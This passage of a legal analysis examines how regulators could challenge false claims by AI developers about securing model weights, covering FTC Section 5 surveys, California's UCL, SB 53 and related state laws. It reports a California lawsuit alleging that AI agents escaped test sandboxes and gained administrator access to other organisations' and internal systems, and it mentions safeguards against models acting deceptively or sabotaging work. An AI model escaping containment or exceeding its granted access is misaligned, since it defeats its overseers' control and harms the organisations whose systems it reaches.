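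Even if every customer stayed, the developer couldn't safely conclude that none of them cared. A customer who believed Anthropic's claim about the whole industry might have stayed because every competitor was just as exposed. Reactions short of leaving also count. For example, a bank might keep its subscription but decide not to let the developer train a customised model on its records.

### What a survey could prove

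Surveys are a widely accepted way to find out whether a statement affects purchases, according to IMS, a litigation consultancy, and companies also use them to rebut the presumption. The results depend heavily on the survey's design. Suppose a research firm randomly divides 600 people who choose AI services for their employers into two groups of 300. One group reads a developer's pledge to protect its model weights from theft, and the other reads a neutral text about the same company, such as a short history of its offices. The firm then asks everyone whether what they read would affect their choice of supplier.

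In the first group, 72 people (24 percent) say yes. In the second, 45 people (15 percent) say yes, although the history of some offices is no reason to choose a chatbot. Some people agree with almost any question, and others want to appear thoughtful, so the researchers subtract the second percentage from the first and estimate the pledge's effect at 9 percentage points.

Chance could account for part of that difference, because another 600 people would give slightly different answers. The usual margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

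1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 300) ≈ 0.063

The difference is therefore 9 points, give or take 6.3, which gives a range of 2.7 to 15.3 points. If the firm repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true difference. The range doesn't include zero, so the pledge probably changed some people's answers. The FTC would emphasise the top of the range and the developer's lawyers the bottom.

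The survey would be reasonable evidence that the pledge matters to some corporate buyers who read it. The developer might object that hardly any customers actually read such pledges, but that objection concerns whether the pledge was likely to reach and mislead them.

The result would not show that weight security made the difference, because the pledge, unlike the history of the offices, mentions security and may only have reminded people to worry about their own data. The researchers could fix this by showing the second group the same pledge with one change, such as an added sentence explaining that the protection does not cover foreign governments. Any difference between the groups would then come from that sentence. This experiment applies Kraft's argument about topics and claims, and a developer that expected a case would be wise to run it first.

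The question is also too vague, because it doesn't ask whether a pledge made people more or less likely to buy, as Jacoby's did. A pledge might "affect" a choice by alarming a buyer who had never realised that anyone could steal a model. It is also easier to tell a researcher that security matters than to change suppliers, which may take months. The results don't cover individual subscribers, because none took part.

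Nine points may be enough. The court's remark about 10 or 15 percent in the Firestone case concerned how many people an advertisement misled, so it doesn't set a minimum here. The effect may also be concentrated in a smaller group. Nine percent of 300 is 27 people. If only 120 of the 300 took the pledge to cover foreign governments, and all 27 were among them, the pledge would have affected more than a fifth of the people who misunderstood it, and those are the people whose choices the FTC cares about. But there is no way to confirm this from the survey, because nobody asked the participants what they thought the pledge meant.

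To find out what buyers think a pledge means, researchers would have to ask them what the text said or suggested about who could steal the weights. Ciba's tests of the Doan's advertisements were surveys of this kind, and the 30 to 45 percent of people who saw a claim of superiority had not said that it would make them buy the pills. A reader can understand a pledge and not care about it, or care about theft without thinking that the pledge rules it out. For an implied claim, such as one suggested by the word "secure", the FTC might need one survey about what the claim means to buyers and another about whether it affects their choices. If a developer has written that no foreign government can steal its models, the meaning is already clear, and only the survey about choices would be worth paying for.

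## State laws that do not depend on a misled buyer

A state attorney general may be able to punish a false statement about how securely model weights are kept without surveying buyers. Every state has its own consumer protection law, and some require less proof than Section 5. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws specifically on frontier AI developers. California's law bans certain misleading statements no matter who hears them.

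### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" and misleading advertising. A practice is "fraudulent" under the UCL if it is likely to deceive members of the public, which is a looser test than in an ordinary fraud suit. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a case about advertisements for sugary cereals, the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs did not have to allege actual deception, reasonable reliance or damage.

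California's attorney general doesn't have to prove that a customer believed the statement and lost money, or that the company knew it was false. Under Proposition 64, which California voters passed in 2004, private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice, but this limit does not apply to public prosecutors.

Courts have mostly interpreted "members of the public" more narrowly than its wording, which could cover the hospital patient who read a developer's false claim in a newspaper. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a case about painkiller advertisements, an appeals court asked what a reasonable consumer would believe, either in the general public or in the group the company had targeted. The statute doesn't mention materiality, but a judge deciding whether a security claim is likely to deceive consumers will probably consider whether any of them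 would care about it.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but violations can add up quickly. In a case about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge counted 275,195 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, a total of about $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court cut this to $302 million because the state had not proved what sales representatives told doctors. It is unclear how a court would count violations for a safety framework that sits on a website for a year. It might find a single violation, or one for every Californian who opened the page.

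*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the main authority on whether the UCL covers statements that don't look like advertising. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued on behalf of the public, alleging that Nike had falsely said that its suppliers' workers were safe from physical abuse, received free meals and health care, and earned on average double the local minimum wage in Southeast Asia. The California Supreme Court ruled that these statements were commercial speech after considering the speaker, the intended audience, and the content of the message. The audience could include reporters and reviewers likely to repeat the message to buyers. The university athletics directors who received Nike's letters were buyers themselves, since they chose shoes for their teams.

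Under the reasoning in *Kasky*, an AI developer that describes its server security to journalists may be engaging in commercial speech, because the press will pass its claims on to customers. But the court looked for statements made to promote sales of the company's products, to an audience that could buy them or influence buyers. A submission to the White House about export controls would be hard to describe that way.

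The decision also came before anyone had proved that Nike's statements were false. Nike settled in 2003 by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. Today Proposition 64 would stop Kasky from suing unless he had lost money or property, but it wouldn't stop the attorney general.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. The case concerns the containment of AI agents rather than the theft of model weights, which a developer could prevent even if its agents escaped.

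The suit is nonetheless the closest any state has come to testing the question for pledges about securing model weights. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, isolated environments that the models could not escape. He calls these statements "misleading to both OpenAI's customers and the public". He also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies.

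Bonta's opening paragraphs don't name the documents in which OpenAI gave these assurances. OpenAI's defence will depend heavily on which documents he uses. If the assurances appeared on a page for business customers, they would be commercial speech under almost any test. If they appeared only in a research paper or a safety framework, the state would need to rely on *Kasky*, and OpenAI could argue that it was informing a public debate about AI risk.

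Bonta is suing under the UCL and for public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the UCL claim to misleading statements about testing. The nuisance claim concerns dangerous conduct that affects a community. It doesn't require the state to prove that anyone read or believed anything, so the state could lose the argument about OpenAI's assurances and still win an order changing how the company runs its tests.

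California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It is also asking for restitution, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Attorney General Bonta had served a subpoena on the company in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

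OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Neither point answers the charge that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false, because other companies' difficulties don't make those assurances true, and reports published after July can't correct what customers believed before then. The first point could still help OpenAI if labs had openly admitted for years that they struggled to control their models. A reasonable customer might then have understood "robust monitoring" as a description of effort rather than a guarantee. As of early December, no court appears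 to have ruled on these questions, and the state has not yet proved its allegations.

If a judge accepts the UCL claim, an attorney general could make nearly the same argument about the security of model weights, since customers cannot inspect a sandbox or a server. The case may also produce evidence about weight security, because Bonta alleges that agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's critical internal systems. If any of those systems controlled access to model weights, the records of that incident would help an enforcer check OpenAI's statements about protecting them.

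The UCL can also reach a company that has been candid about danger. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of building systems they cannot control. The nonprofits use the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence, including a statement in Anthropic's amended share registration that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one AI disaster. A developer that admits its weaknesses has a good defence to a deception claim, but the admission may help a plaintiff argue that carrying on regardless is unfair. As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property, and this requirement could easily end their case early.

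### The suits by Florida and eight other states

Other states have based their cases on more ordinary marketing. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of violating the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and creating a public nuisance. The state brings no federal claims, but its legislature has told judges to give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5, so Florida courts may well have the same doubts about security pledges.

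Florida relies on advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a farm and a tamale business, posts assuring parents that it is safe for teenagers, and Altman's remark that users would have a team of "Ph.D. level experts" in their pocket. It contrasts these statements with examples of the chatbot's errors and with harm to users. None of the statements under Florida's marketing heading concerns the security of model weights.

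One of them does resemble a safety framework, though. Florida quotes a page on OpenAI's website about its approach to safety and alignment that calls safety "core to our mission". The page has no price or sign-up button, yet the state treats it as part of a campaign to attract users. This gives some support to the argument that a framework is marketing, but the support is weak because the quoted passage is close to puffery and Florida cites it alongside real advertisements. A judge could rule for the state without deciding whether the page would have been deceptive by itself.

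Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October. According to Levy, the suits concern dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia and violence, and harm to children. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. Levy mentions no claim about how OpenAI protects its model weights.

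It makes sense that these states started with claims about child safety. A parent who chose a chatbot because its developer called it safe for teenagers is clearly a consumer, and the alleged injury is to her own child. She has a direct interest in whether that claim is true. Such an interest is much harder to show for a claim about who can copy a file on a server.

### California's SB 53

California addressed this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

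California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it conspicuously on its website, and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to several subjects, including its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because this includes internal parties, a developer can't describe only its defences against outside hackers. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by stating truthfully that its defences against insiders are poor.

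The law bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about how they carry out, or comply with, their own frameworks.

A false claim about weight security could violate either ban. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model, expressly including storing it, will contribute to one of several kinds of incident, such as a biological attack, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A state lawyer could therefore argue that guarding the weights is part of managing the risk, although some thefts would have purely commercial effects. The ban on misdescribing the framework is simpler to apply because the state doesn't have to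 predict what a thief would do. It could cover, for example, a large developer that falsely states that it follows its framework's rule requiring two employees to approve access to the weights.

If the developer made that statement in a letter to a university researcher, and no customer ever saw it, the FTC would almost certainly lose under Section 5 because the letter affected nobody's choice of product. SB 53's ban does not mention consumers or purchases. The attorney general would have to show that the company was a large frontier developer and that the statement concerned its framework and was materially false or misleading.

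SB 53 doesn't define "materially", however, and no court has yet interpreted it. It would be odd to read a law about mass casualties as covering only false statements that matter to buyers, though the developer might argue for that reading. A court would more likely consider whether the statement could have affected how officials or the public understood the danger. That test would cover a false claim about who can copy a dangerous model, but not a wrong date for a routine password change.

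The law is more lenient than Section 5 towards honest mistakes. Neither ban applies to a company's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely repeated a claim about a control that nobody had checked for a year would have acted in good faith, but probably not reasonably.

| | Section 5 | UCL, in a case by the attorney general | SB 53 |
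|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the statement must be likely to mislead | Reasonable consumers | Members of the public, usually judged as reasonable consumers | No particular audience |
| Whether an honest mistake is a defence | No | No | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| Maximum penalty | Generally none until the company violates an order | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Who can enforce it | The FTC | The attorney general and other public prosecutors; private parties can bring their own cases if they lost money or property | The attorney general |

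Penalties under SB 53 apply only to large developers and depend on how serious the violation is, with a maximum of $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which allows up to $2,500 per violation, it would take 400 violations to reach $1 million. A state might reach that number quickly if a false claim appeared in material sent to hundreds of customers.

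SB 53 also makes redactions easier to check. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If SB 53 required one of Anthropic's redacted reports, the attorney general could later obtain any caveat that was removed and compare it with the published sentence it qualified.

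The law's reporting requirement is weak on theft. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but unauthorised access to model weights or theft of them counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model and kept it for research, the developer might not have to report it for years. The developer could still break the law by telling the public that its security had worked.

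SB 53's broad ban is open to a constitutional challenge because it isn't limited to commercial speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. A developer prosecuted for a misleading remark in a debate about AI policy would cite that case. The state could answer that SB 53 applies only to material statements by companies about their own dangerous products, and excuses reasonable mistakes. That answer is strong for a false list of controls but much weaker for a scientist's disputed opinion about how likely a catastrophe is, which SB 53 could also cover.

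### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned only knowingly false or misleading statements about the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version appears to adopt California's ban and its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If so, the amendment would make violations easier to prove, because the state would no longer need evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or misleading.

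The New York law also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish frameworks that address the security of their model weights. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Customers and bystanders can't sue under the Act, so a person injured through the use of a stolen model would need another legal basis for compensation.

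Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two laws. Its most important addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit could make a false statement much easier to prove. An attorney general who doubts a developer's published claim about a control now needs a whistleblower or a subpoena to check it. Once an outside auditor has told a developer in writing that a control isn't working, the developer would find it hard to argue that it acted reasonably if it kept advertising that control.

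These laws do not cover statements that companies made before the laws took effect. A state would have to rely on its ordinary consumer protection law to challenge anything a developer said about its model weights in 2023 or 2024.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public dispute over SB 53 came a few weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model behaving deceptively or sabotaging the company's work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

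OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said these safeguards were necessary only if a model had both High cybersecurity capability and the ability to act autonomously for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that second ability.

This argument would be very weak under Section 5. Programmers choose a coding model because it writes good code, and few would have switched to a competitor over an internal safeguard against sabotage. Their preferences don't matter under SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and treats failure to do so as a violation even if the company never says anything false. If the Midas Project is right about what the framework required, the attorney general would need only the framework's text and the release records to prove a violation.

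The good-faith exception applies to misleading statements but not to the duty to comply. OpenAI could use the ambiguity to defend its public claim that it had followed the law, since a company can reasonably misread an unclear sentence. It would have a harder time using good faith to excuse the release itself, because a judge would have to decide what the sentence meant and might have little sympathy for a company that misread its own wording. But courts are often reluctant to penalize companies for breaking an unclear rule. California does not appear to have brought a case over the allegation, and Bonta cites only the UCL and the nuisance statute on the title page of his November suit.

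A dispute about model weights could follow the same course, even though this one did not involve theft, and a definite commitment would again be easier for the state to enforce than a vague one. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, since they choose the commitments themselves and face penalties for breaking them. A developer can also weaken a commitment, provided it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

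### Frameworks that the law requires

California requires developers to publish a framework. A company could argue that ordinary deception law doesn't apply to this document because the company published it to comply with the state's order, not to win customers.

Privacy policies show why that defence is incomplete. Since 2004 California has required commercial websites that collect personal information from its residents to post a privacy policy. The FTC has still brought many deception cases over privacy policies, without having to show that the companies posted them voluntarily. A website owner who must describe how the site uses personal data still decides what to write, and can write the truth. California also penalises owners who break their posted policies knowingly or through material negligence.

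SB 53 similarly requires a large developer to describe how it secures its model weights, but it doesn't require the developer to say that a second employee approves access or that its protections "ensure" confidentiality. If such a claim is false, the company can't argue that the law required it.

The comparison is less helpful on whether customers are likely to see the document and care about it. Frameworks under SB 53 mainly inform officials, researchers and the wider public about rare disasters, so a judge might want more evidence that a framework had reached customers.

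A required framework also might not be commercial speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and extremism. The court held that these reports were probably not commercial speech, because they required companies to reveal opinions on contested issues and went beyond stating the terms of a sale.

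Much of a safety framework, such as a company's view of how much risk is acceptable, resembles those reports. A statement that a second employee must approve access to the weights differs because it describes an existing business practice and involves no political opinion. If the developer had also pasted that statement into a bank's security questionnaire, the state could apply ordinary consumer protection law to the questionnaire answer and SB 53 to the framework.
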